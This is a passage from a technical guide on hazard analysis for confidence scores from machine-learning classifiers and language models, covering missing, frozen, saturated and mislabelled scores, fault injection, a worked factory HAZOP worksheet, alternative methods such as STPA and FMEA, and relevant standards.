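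Google later withdrew log probabilities from newer models. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that requests to two Gemini models had worked until that day and then failed with an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug. Someone who appeared to be Google staff replied that it was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return them. LossFunctionary got a similar answer in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* about a redesigned interface that had no field for them.

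According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned them for up to 20 alternatives per token, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return up to five in some configurations.

A team that loses its score can ask the model to state its confidence or add an external scorer. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer of the same name on answers from seven language models. It achieved an AUROC of 0.862 when predicting whether new answers from those models were correct. The team must calibrate any replacement score and choose a new threshold for it.

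Scores may also be missing more often on wrong answers than on right ones, or the reverse. Fable 5 stated no numerical confidence for 4 of its 122 answers when Sánchez gave it the full folder of documents, and the grader marked all four wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found the opposite in seven small models, where the software failed to extract a score from 18.8% of correct answers and 10.1% of wrong ones.

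Which scores go missing matters for the choice of default. If 200 of the factory's scores go missing at random and count as passes, the line accepts about 6 extra errors. If all 200 belong to difficult parts that would have scored 0.70, it accepts 60. A team should therefore measure the error rate among outputs without a score.

### Default and frozen values

A failed score often reaches the consumer as an ordinary-looking number. In Google Cloud's speech recognition interface, a confidence of 0.0 means that no confidence was set (*google.cloud.videointelligence v1p1beta1.types.SpeechRecognitionAlternative*). A gate that treats this as a probability will defer the output. But if a programmer uses the same default in an uncertainty field, the gate will treat zero as complete certainty and accept the output.

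Another common substitute is NaN ("not a number"), which software uses for undefined results. A carelessly written softmax can produce it when a logit is so large that $e^z$ exceeds the largest number the computer can store. In most programming languages, any comparison of size with NaN is false. A gate with the rule "defer if the score is below 0.95" would therefore accept the part, while one with the rule "accept if the score is at least 0.95" would defer it. The two rules give the same result for every valid score, so ordinary tests would not reveal the difference.

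A buffer can also keep sending the last score after the scoring software has stopped. In the factory, there is a nine in ten chance that this score is 0.99, in which case the line accepts every part. If it is 0.70, every part goes to the reviewers. The part number required by the design intent would reveal that the score is old, unless other software attaches the current part's number to it.

In that case, the gate can look for long runs of identical scores. The right limit depends on how often identical scores occur normally. The factory's score is 0.99 for 90% of parts, so if consecutive parts are unrelated, a run of at least 150 starts about

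$$10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{150} \approx 0.00014$$

times a day, or once in 20 years. An alarm after 150 identical scores would thus almost never be false. By then the line would have accepted about six wrong labels, four or five more than usual. A classifier that reports many decimal places rarely repeats a score exactly, so its alarm could sound after a handful of repeats.

### Scores that hardly vary

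Rounding can make a working score almost constant. If a display or message format keeps one decimal place, both 0.96 and 0.99 become 1.0. Very large logits also have this effect: with two classes, a gap of 20 between the logits gives a softmax score so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. No threshold can separate outputs whose scores have been rounded to the same value.

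Language models can produce nearly constant scores without any software fault. Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and told them to add a confidence from 0 to 100 to each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated scores were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a score below 50. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68, so the few lower scores carried some information, but a score that is the same for nearly every input is of little use to a gate.

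Asking for confidence in words did not help. When Cacioli offered ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models, all of which had previously answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. This particular prompt may be to blame, but a team should still measure accuracy again after changing how it asks for confidence.

Cacioli proposes rejecting a score as degenerate if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of the scores fall on the same side of 0.5. The factory's original score would fail both tests, because it has only two values, both above 0.5, yet it catches 77% of the errors. A better check for a gate is the share of outputs on each side of the threshold in use. At the factory's threshold of 0.95, 90% of outputs are above and 10% are below.

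### What a model's internal state reveals

A score can also vary widely and still be meaningless. Goel and colleagues found this in five variants of small open models: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, and Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and turned them into 1,400 worked traces. In 900 of these, they replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, such as a figure ten times too large, and carried the mistake into the later steps.

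When the models had to state their confidence in a fixed format, the scores collapsed to the two ends of the scale. Answers with scores at the top were wrong about as often as answers with scores at the bottom. Goel and colleagues do not report the two error rates or how many scores collapsed, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. A check for low variance would miss such scores, because an even split between 0 and 1 has the largest variance possible.

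The models' internal activations did contain information about the mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to detect whether an earlier step was wrong. Its AUROC was above 0.98 in all five variants, and stayed above 0.91 for kinds of mistake absent from its training data.

They then tested whether the probe could predict which mistakes would lead to a wrong final answer on a problem the model could otherwise solve. Here its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.53, no better than chance. A likely explanation is that the activations reflect the earlier mistake whether or not the model recovers from it.

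Signals from the token probabilities did worse than the probe at recognising earlier mistakes. One such signal, entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For the reasoning variant of Qwen3-4B, peak entropy had an AUROC of 0.308, because entropy tended to be lower after a mistake than without one. Peak entropy was therefore inverted as a signal of mistakes in the corrupted context, but its AUROC for predicting wrong final answers was exactly 0.5.

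Acting on the probe's warnings had mixed results. On 65 traces with Qwen2.5-3B, regenerating the suspect step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Generating several continuations and using the probe to choose among them corrected four answers and made one wrong. Reminding the model to recheck its work changed nothing.

These results may not carry over to a deployed system. Even without an inserted mistake, the standard variants solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, and the reasoning variant solved 12.8%. The reasoning variant's answers averaged about 90 tokens on the corrupted problems, which is very short for extended reasoning, so a length limit may have cut them off. The reported percentages are also consistent with testing each model on a subset of 86 problems. If that was the sample size, the tests of failure prediction relied on at most 27 failures per model,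 too few for a precise AUROC.

### Current frontier models

Outsiders can't run such a probe on closed models because they can't access the activations, but they can test stated confidence. In Sánchez's test with only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, so a threshold of 90 would have caught none of its 21 errors. A higher threshold might still have separated some of those errors from the correct answers. Fable 5 gave 26 answers a confidence below 90, and these included 8 of its 13 errors.

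GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence also barely changed between tasks. It was 97.9 on a quiz about charts, where the model was right 97.1% of the time, and about as high on the documents, where accuracy was 14 points lower. The score looked well calibrated on the easier task mainly because the model was nearly always right.

Other frontier results are better when compared with the Brier score of a constant confidence. For a model that is right with frequency $a$, the best constant is $a$, which scores $a(1-a)$. Any model that scores lower must be varying its confidence in a useful way. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.0% of the questions from ffrench-Constant and colleagues correctly, so the best constant would have scored 0.182, while the model scored 0.103. GPT-5 at its standard setting scored 0.117, against 0.179 for the best constant. A model can fail this comparison because of overconfidence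 alone, so a poor result does not prove that its confidence is meaningless.

Better prompts can spread the scores out. Hsiao asked ten commercial models to judge whether a text was supported by its source, warned them that they had been overconfident in the past, and told them to argue for both answers before deciding. Calibration error fell in all ten models, including a drop from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points in the older models and raised it by 0.7 points in the newer ones. The scores also covered more of the scale, but a team still has to check the AUROC because random numbers would also spread out.

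### Scores for a different event

The probe in the arithmetic study measures whether an earlier step was wrong. Using its output as confidence in the final answer would be using a score for the wrong event, which falls under the guideword "Other than".

The name of a software field can mislead developers about what its score measures. Amazon's cloud service AWS has a function that compares a face in one photograph with the faces in another. According to AWS's *API CompareFaces*, the "confidence" field gives the confidence that a box in the image contains a face, while a separate "similarity" field measures how closely the two faces match. If a developer used the confidence field to decide whether to unlock a door, a clear photograph of a stranger could open it.

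Neither range and variance checks nor a test with photographs of employees and empty corridors would reveal this error. The employees' faces would score high and the corridors low, so the door would seem to work. The test must include cases where one event occurs without the other, such as a clear photograph of the wrong person. For the factory, the equivalent is a sharp photograph of a part with the wrong label. If the score measures image quality instead of the chance that the label is right, it will be high.

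### Choosing what happens without a score

Engineers call a gate fail-open if it accepts outputs without a valid score and fail-closed if it blocks or defers them. The factory's design intent is a fail-closed gate that sends any part without a score to a reviewer. This works while few scores are missing, because the reviewers have room for 200 more parts a day, which is enough if about 2.2% of scores go missing at random.

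A total failure soon exceeds this. If the line runs around the clock, it handles about 417 parts an hour, and about 42 of those would have gone to the reviewers anyway. A one-hour failure therefore sends them 375 extra parts, which take almost two days to clear.

In other systems, failing closed is itself dangerous or impossible, as in the earlier examples of emergency braking and aircraft. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes how railway components exchange regular signals to show that they are working. If a component stays silent for many cycles, the system treats it as broken. A classifier that sends nothing when its confidence is low could trigger a response meant for a breakdown. It should instead report that it is working but has no reliable answer.

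The team should choose an explicit fallback for each use and write it into the design intent. In the factory, the choice can depend on what a wrong label costs. Without a score, the gate knows only that 96.1% of labels are right on average. By the earlier cost rule, acting on such a label is worthwhile only if an error costs less than

$$\frac{1}{1-0.961} \approx 26$$

reviews. A trim panel might qualify. The part for which an error costs 50 reviews does not, and neither does the brake component, so the line should hold both until a reviewer is free or the score returns. If it makes mostly such parts, it must slow to the 1,200 parts a day that the reviewers can check.

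### Flags, timeouts and fault injection

A validity flag is a separate field that shows the consumer whether the score is usable and, if not, why. It should start as "invalid" and change only after the software has calculated a score, so that a crash before then leaves it at "invalid", the safe state. With a flag, the software no longer needs a special number such as 0.0 to signal a missing score.

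The factory's gate has a timeout of 200 milliseconds, after which it treats the score as missing. It must also discard any score that arrives later, or it may apply that score to the next part. If 1% of scores miss the limit, the timeout removes 100 a day, and availability falls to 99%, below the required 99.9%. The team should therefore measure response times under full load before setting the limit.

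A range check rejects impossible values, such as a confidence of 85 sent on a scale of 0 to 100 to a gate that uses 0 to 1. Without the check, 85 would pass any threshold. The check can't catch a stated confidence of 1 on the same scale, because 1 means 1% on that scale but certainty on the gate's. For a two-class softmax score, the check can also reject anything below 0.5.

Fault injection means causing each failure deliberately and observing what the whole system does. The following tests are a suggestion for the factory.

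| Injected fault | What should detect it |
|---|---|
| Stop the scoring software | Timeout |
| Delay every score by 300 milliseconds | Timeout, with the late score discarded |
| Send NaN or 0.0 marked "not calculated" | Validity flag |
| Send 85 instead of 0.85 | Range check |
| Repeat the last score with new part numbers | Alarm for identical scores |
| Shuffle valid scores among the parts | Number of errors the reviewers find |

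Shuffled scores have the right range, variance and average, so only a comparison with the true answers can reveal the fault. The reviewers normally find about 30 errors in every 100 deferred parts, but with shuffled scores they would find about four, so the fault would be obvious within the first few hundred deferrals. Because a correct alarm is of little use if the gate does not respond to it, each test should continue until the team has seen the fallback start, run and hand back control.

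### Withholding doubtful outputs

Some designs create missing outputs on purpose. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) introduced SPROUT, a wrapper that withholds a classifier's output if it is probably wrong. A missing label is easy to detect and plan for, unlike a wrong one, which can have unpredictable effects on the rest of a system.

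SPROUT can use nine kinds of uncertainty measure. Some use the classifier's own probabilities, such as the softmax maximum. Others compare its output with those of other classifiers, or measure how unusual the input is. A second classifier uses all these measures to determine whether to release the output. For data in tables, this second classifier is a random forest (30 decision trees that vote) trained on more than 13 million examples of right and wrong outputs. It can work with a new dataset without retraining.

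The best result came from a simple classifier that mislabelled 22.63% of cases in a network-security dataset. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of its outputs, and the rest were all correct. This was probably largely because SPROUT compares the classifier with others, including XGBoost, which is usually much stronger on such data. An engineer in this position should also consider using the stronger classifier directly.

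Other results were less impressive. When Khokhar and colleagues later tested SPROUT on images, it reduced one food-recognition network's wrong outputs from 16.7% to 3.3%, but it removed only a small share of the errors on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. For classifiers trained without labels, it at least halved the errors but left many in one of the two test datasets.

The drawback of omission is clearest for a decision tree on another network-security dataset. In 10,000 outputs, the tree would make 1,480 errors. SPROUT would withhold 740 of them and release the rest. It would also withhold about 500 correct outputs, so only 60% of its omissions would be errors. The share of inputs that received a correct answer would fall from 85.2% to 80.2%. In the factory, those 1,240 omissions a day would be 40 more than the reviewers can handle. SPROUT's decision is also just yes or no,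 so the reviewers can't start with the most doubtful parts unless the factory keeps the underlying measures.

SPROUT also slows classification, which took four to five times as long with the wrapper as without it in Khokhar and colleagues' experiments. A classifier that needs 60 milliseconds would then need at least 240, past the factory's limit of 200, so the gate would treat every score as missing. The team could drop the slowest measures, but SPROUT would then probably miss more errors.

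## From deviations to consequences, safeguards and a finished worksheet

Some departures from the design intent do no harm. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes a robot that helps elderly patients stand up and walk. It checks its battery before it starts to lift someone. If the charge is too low and the robot starts anyway, it may stop partway and the patient may fall. If the charge is sufficient but the robot's estimate is too low, the robot does not start and the patient is confused, which the study's worksheet rates as harmless. The study therefore recommended using the lower bound of the charge estimate.

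The factory can't copy that remedy, because scores that are too low overload its reviewers. A team has to work out the consequence of each deviation for each consumer before deciding which deviations need action.

### Harmless deviations and hazardous accuracy

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) treats accuracy and safety as separate properties of an output. It measures how far the output is from the true or best value, then compares that distance with a limit for accuracy, a limit from the requirements and a limit for safety. An inaccurate output can therefore still be safe. An output can also be accurate but unsafe. For example, a lane-keeping network may precisely locate an old lane marking that roadworkers have replaced, and the car can then drift into the next lane.

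They also distinguish behaviour the developers expect from behaviour nobody anticipated. The two distinctions give four "hazard contribution modes", which the table applies to the factory.

| Mode | Factory example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | Labels scored 0.99 are right 99% of the time, and the line accepts 90 wrong ones a day |
| Expected with error | Night-shift scores are too high, and the team knows this but has not changed the gate |
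| Unexpected and accurate | Dirt on the lens makes thousands of parts hard to classify, their scores correctly fall, and the review queue overflows |
| Unexpected with error | A new supplier's finish hides cracks, and the scores stay at 0.99 |

A guideword study can easily miss the 90 wrong labels. Qi and colleagues explain that HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations. Here there is no deviation, so the worksheet should have a row for the system working as intended. If 90 errors a day are too many, recalibration won't help, and the factory needs a better classifier or more reviews.

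A deviation can also occur without a hazard. If the scores for 100 parts a day dropped from 0.99 to 0.90 while 99% of those parts' labels were still right, the scores would be underconfident, but the reviewers could handle the extra parts because they have room for 200 more.

Smith and colleagues suggest that developers can largely prevent the expected modes through better data, training and testing, while handling the unexpected modes depends more on monitoring in operation and being able to disengage the component. They illustrate this with examples but do not test it, and they leave out interactions between components. Those interactions matter a great deal for a confidence score, because it does harm only through what a consumer does with it.

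### Which deviations to treat first

The table compares the factory's results for each guideword, on the assumption that reviewers decide on deferred parts the same day, bench tests of accepted parts take two days, and someone alerted by an alarm fixes a missing score within an hour.

| Condition | Parts sent to reviewers | Errors caught per day | Errors accepted per day | Time to detection | Extra errors accepted by then |
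|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | – | – |
| More | 1,000 | 300 | 450 | 3 days | 1,080 |
| Less, overflow waved through | 3,000 | 128 | 262 | 1 day | 172 |
| Reverse | 1,000 | 9 | 381 | 1 day | 291 |
| Late: old calibration | 1,000 | 300 | 270 | 5 days | 900 |
| Late: score arrives one part late | 1,000 | 39 | 351 | 1 day | 261 |
| No, with a fail-open gate | 0 | 0 | 390 | 1 hour | about 12 |

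An old calibration adds only 180 errors a day, compared with 300 for a missing score, but it does far more damage per episode because it takes five days to detect. If the scoring software crashed once a month, the crashes would add about 150 errors a year, far fewer than a single episode of old calibration.

More and Late also involve new mistakes by the classifier. In the other rows, the classifier makes the same 390 errors as before, but the gate sends fewer of them to someone who would catch them.

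A common alternative is the risk priority number from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that lists how each component or process step can fail. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the three ratings. Counting errors is more informative where the factory has the data, but the team must still consider severity separately, because 12 wrong labels on brake components may matter more than 900 on trim panels.

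### The combined worksheet

The worksheet below is a proposal based on the factory example, and no team has tried it in a real study. Each row gives one cause, though a full worksheet would have several rows for most deviations.

| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consumer | Consequence | Test | Safeguard | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None: the score meets its intent | One in a hundred labels at 0.99 is wrong | Gate | 90 wrong labels a day | Compare accepted errors with the harm they do | Later inspection of critical parts | Brake components need a confidence above 0.995 or a review |
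| More | At 0.99, over 1.3% of labels are wrong | The classifier misses cracks under a new surface finish | Gate | 360 extra wrong labels a day | Bench-test a random 200 accepted parts | Hold the affected parts | Detection within three days of a rise to 5% |
| Less | Labels scored 0.90 are 99% right | New lamp | Gate and reviewers | 3,000 deferrals for 1,200 places | Measure accuracy just below the threshold | Queue sorted by score | No deferred part leaves without a review |
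| Reverse | On one shift, wrong labels score higher than correct ones | Shortcut in the training images | Gate | Reviewers catch 5 of 55 errors on that shift | AUROC for each shift, using parts from both sides of the threshold | Separate random checks for each shift | No automatic acceptance on a shift with an AUROC below 0.5 |
| Late | The calibration no longer fits | More parts come from the night shift | Gate | 180 extra wrong labels a day | Pool three days of bench tests | Expiry date for the calibration | Response within 11 days of the change |
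| Late | The gate applies each score to the next part | Overloaded computer | Gate | Reviewers catch 39 of 390 errors | Delay the scores deliberately | Match part numbers | The gate rejects every mismatched score |
| No | No valid score arrives | Software crash | Gate | 300 extra wrong labels a day if the gate fails open | Stop the software deliberately | Timeout and validity flag | The line slows to the reviewers' pace within a minute |

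Each entry in the last column should be specific enough for an engineer to build and test. "Monitor calibration" would not qualify, because it gives no limit, deadline or response.

### One row for a vehicle

The same columns work for a different consumer. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies a specification for AI in road vehicles to a self-driving car's stop-sign detector. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the camera frames where one is on the car's path within 80 metres. The chosen model met its accuracy requirement in simulated haze up to a level of 0.5.

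Suppose engineers add a fallback that slows the car when the view is too poor. The detector gives no confidence score to a sign it misses, so the fallback needs a separate score for each frame. This score is the probability that the detector would find a stop sign within 80 metres if there were one. The fallback starts when the score drops below 0.95.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guideword | More |
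| Deviation | In haze above 0.5, the score stays above 0.95, although the detector finds signs in only 70% of frames |
| Cause | The engineers fitted the score on clear images |
| Consumer | Fallback trigger |
| Consequence | The car continues at 30 mph, detects the sign too late to stop and enters the junction |
| Test | Drive past signs at known positions in fog, and compare the score with the share of frames in which the detector finds the sign |
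| Safeguard | A map of stop signs, used with the car's GPS position |
| Derived requirement | In haze above 0.5, the score drops below 0.95 within one second, and the car then slows to 17 mph or less |

The speed is based on the assumption that the detector still finds signs reliably from 20 metres in such haze. A car at 17 mph (27 km/h) can stop within that distance on a wet road, according to the stopping-distance formula in the section on Late. The map doesn't depend on visibility, but it won't include a temporary stop sign at roadworks.

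Hawkins's accuracy requirement would not detect this deviation. It sets a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, which uses confidence scores only to rank detections, so halving every score would leave the result unchanged.

One of the safety requirements also contains an ambiguous probability. Where no stop sign exists, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that at least 99% of such frames must be free of false detections, or that the detector must never report a false sign with a confidence above 99%. At ten frames a second, even a 1% rate of false detections would produce one about every ten seconds, so the car would have to combine several frames before braking.

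### Common causes and shared safeguards

Hawkins points out that the car has many frames in which to find each sign. But fog or a parked lorry can hide the sign in every frame, and mud on the sign can spoil every image of it, so the extra frames may add little protection.

Deviations can also share a cause. Suppose a new supplier delivers 600 of the factory's daily parts, and their smooth finish hides cracks. The classifier labels 500 of them with a score of 0.99, but 150 of those labels are wrong. The other 100 have harmless scratches and score 0.70, but only 5 of their labels are wrong.

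This one change produces three deviations. The labels scored 0.99 are right only 70% of the time (More), the supplier's parts have an AUROC of 0.41 (Reverse), and the factory last checked its calibration before the supplier started (Late). A single delivery is enough to cause all three together, but a team that treated them as independent, each with a 1% chance per month, would expect that only once in a million months.

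The usual remedy for each deviation would not solve the problem. Temperature scaling would lower the scores but leave them in the wrong order, and recalibrating on all parts would hardly reflect this supplier, which provides 6% of them. The reviewers can't take on the extra 500 parts either, so the factory has to hold this supplier's parts until it has a better classifier or more reviewers.

Safeguards can also fail together. The factory might have one alarm for a change in average confidence and another for a change in the number of deferrals. Both alarms depend on the score. Under More, neither the average nor the number of deferrals changes, so the worksheet would list two safeguards that both fail.

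Engineers often estimate this effect with a beta factor, the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a common cause. If each of two alarms misses a fraction $p$ of dangerous changes, the chance that both miss one is roughly

$$\beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2$$

If each alarm misses a change with probability $p = 0.1$ and the misses have no common cause, both alarms miss 1% of changes. If half of each alarm's misses have a common cause, both miss 5.3%. This shared fraction, called the beta factor, is usually hard to measure, so it helps to list what each safeguard depends on.

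| Safeguard | Score | Camera | Reviewers | Bench tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on average confidence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alarm on the number of deferrals | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Monitor of image features | No | Yes | No | No |
| Review of deferred parts, from photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random checks of accepted parts | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The team can cross out every safeguard marked "Yes" in one column and see which remain. If the score is wrong, the factory still has the image monitor and the random checks. If the camera fails, only the random checks remain.

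The reviewers' limited capacity is a less obvious weak point. When the new lamp lowers the scores, deferred parts fill all 1,200 review places and the random checks stop. Underconfidence on some parts therefore disables the main safeguard against overconfidence on others. The factory could reserve 200 places for the checks, but that would leave 1,000 for deferred parts, with no spare capacity for days when more parts than usual are deferred.

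Smith and colleagues recommend redundant components that are diverse enough, with a monitor that detects when they disagree. A second classifier that uses the same photographs and training labels may not be diverse enough. Somebody also has to respond to the monitor. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) designed a monitoring dashboard for an app that recommends hiking trails. When they analysed their own design, they found nothing to ensure that an operator would check the dashboard regularly, or keep checking it after too many notifications.

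### When remedies conflict

Raising the threshold is the obvious response to too many accepted errors, but it can increase them. If the reviewers can check $K$ parts, and the gate defers a larger number $D$ containing $E$ errors, reviewers who choose at random catch on average

$$K \times \frac{E}{D}$$

errors. Once they are at capacity, they catch more only if the error rate among deferred parts rises. A higher threshold normally adds parts with a lower error rate, so it has the opposite effect.

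In the factory, a threshold above 0.99 would defer all 10,000 parts, and the reviewers would catch about 47 of the 390 errors. If the line then accepted the unreviewed parts, it would let through 343 errors a day instead of 90. Sorting the queue by score would avoid this, as long as the scores were not inverted.

Other remedies conflict too, such as a rule that steadies a vehicle's score but makes it late.

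After accepting a change, the team should recheck every row with the same consumer or the same limited resource. Guiochet's worksheets make this easier because they number each hazard and recommendation and list the rows they came from. If two requirements can't both be met, the person responsible for the system should decide which has priority and record the harm that remains.

### Objections to HAZOP, and the alternatives

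HAZOP examines one deviation at a time. Primatech warns that a study focused on individual parts of a system can miss scenarios with causes in more than one part. The worksheet's six deviations form only 15 pairs, so the team can discuss each pair. For instance, if the scoring software crashes when the new lamp has already filled the review queue, the factory has nowhere to send the parts.

Larger combinations need a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the events that could cause it. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use HAZOP to find hazards and then fault trees to derive numerical requirements for a classifier. A simple version works for the factory. If the line may accept at most 50 errors a day and the reviewers catch 77% of all errors, the classifier may make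 at most about 217 errors a day.

HAZOP results also depend on who does the analysis, and the number of rows can grow quickly. Guiochet's figures for three robots are relevant to both objections. The counts below combine the analyses of each robot's tasks and of the messages between robot and user.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations given a concrete meaning | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
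| Factory robot, PHRIENDS project | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 21 |
| Walking aid, MIRAS project | 993 | 297 (30%) | 16 |
| Factory robot, SAPHARI project | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 28 |

A different analyst studied each robot. The two factory robots were similar machines, so much of the gap between 45% and 6% may come from the analysts' habits. The analyst who interpreted the fewest deviations listed the most hazards, so a longer worksheet is not necessarily better. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time, and colleagues and domain experts reviewed the results.

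The method also found every hazard from an earlier workshop on the walking aid, and new ones such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff. That is encouraging, but the comparison comes from the method's developer. Guiochet also notes that the worksheets do not record environmental conditions such as lighting, which a worksheet for confidence scores must include.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures, as *RL-STPA* (2026) explains. Hong and colleagues describe four steps, in which analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the controllers and their feedback, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause those actions. An action may be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short.

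In the factory, the main control action is accepting a part. A feedback diagram would show that the factory learns the true answer for deferred parts but not for accepted ones. A team using guidewords would probably find this gap only when it tried to write a test for More. STPA would also include the 90 wrong labels from the start, because it begins with losses instead of deviations.

FMEA is more useful for finding causes. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, applies it to eleven steps of developing and deploying a model. One failure it lists is validating a model on data that is not independent of its training data, which makes the model look more reliable than it is. That failure belongs in the cause column under the guideword More. The team has not yet published an applied example showing the method's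 benefits.

The evidence on which method finds more is limited. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees, but not HAZOP, on safety-critical software. On average, participants who used STPA were 12% more effective than those who used FMEA but took 22 minutes longer. They were 21% more effective than those who used fault trees but took 28 minutes longer.

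*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA, found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but took more time and was more complex. The same paper introduces DeepSTPA, so this is not an independent test. Finding more hazards also doesn't prove that a method finds the important ones. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes found in advance with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime, which takes years.

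None of this evidence concerns confidence scores, so the choice is a matter of judgement. A reasonable approach is to draw the control and feedback loops first, then apply the guidewords to the score, and use FMEA to look for causes in the development process. A small team could skip the full FMEA but should still draw the loops, because missing feedback affects so many rows.

### What the standards cover

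IEC 61882, the HAZOP standard, provides the method, but a team has to define the design intent of its own signal. Primatech (2017) says that the 2016 edition describes HAZOP as a way to identify risks rather than hazards, but that this makes no practical difference in process safety.

ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault, such as when a sensor performs poorly in fog. Schmitt and colleagues report that the standard calls for an analysis of how developers train a machine-learning model but does not prescribe a technique for it.

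*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has clauses on requirements for managing uncertainty, the design of metrics and thresholds, and safety analysis, as well as an STPA example. None of its clause headings mentions calibration or confidence scores, and the one containing the word "confidence" is about trust in software tools. The document leaves hazard analysis to other standards, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that it assumes engineers have already done the safety analysis of the whole system. A team using it therefore still has to work out what each consumer does with the score.

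The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will set requirements for AI in safety functions in any industry. DIN's project page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, lists terminology, risk factors, methods and architectures in the scope but does not mention confidence scores. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, an earlier proposal for a separate standard, argued that existing and planned documents, including this series, did not consider uncertainty quantification in detail. Later drafts may do so.

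The most relevant document is DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification published in English. Its table of contents, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists separate requirements on calibration, overconfidence and system integration, with examples on drone landing and traffic signs. An international specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, was at an early stage when its catalogue entry was last updated in August 2024.

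### When the worksheet is complete

Guiochet cautions that no single technique can find every hazard, so a complete worksheet does not prove that a system is safe. An assessor can still check whether the team has finished its planned work, and the following criteria are a proposal for doing so.

- The design intent has a measurable limit for each item, and the owner of each consumer has agreed to it.
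- Every combination of guideword and consumer has a row or a written reason for leaving it out. There is also a row for the system working as intended.
- Each row describes one cause and keeps it apart from the deviation and the consequence.
- Each test has a result, a date, a sample size and an interval, including separate results for important subgroups. A planned test does not count.
- The team has triggered each automatic safeguard in the complete system and seen the consumer respond. For safeguards that depend on people, it has measured how many cases they can handle in the busiest hour.
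- The team has checked which safeguards share a score, sensor, computer or group of people, and at least one safeguard against each serious deviation still works if the score is wrong.
- Each derived requirement has a limit, a deadline and an owner, and the team has checked its effect on the other rows.
- The assumptions are in a list that domain experts have reviewed. The factory's figures assume that reviewers catch every error they see. If they caught only 90%, the line would accept 120 errors a day instead of 90.
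- The worksheet names the events that reopen it, such as a new model version, supplier, camera, threshold or consumer.
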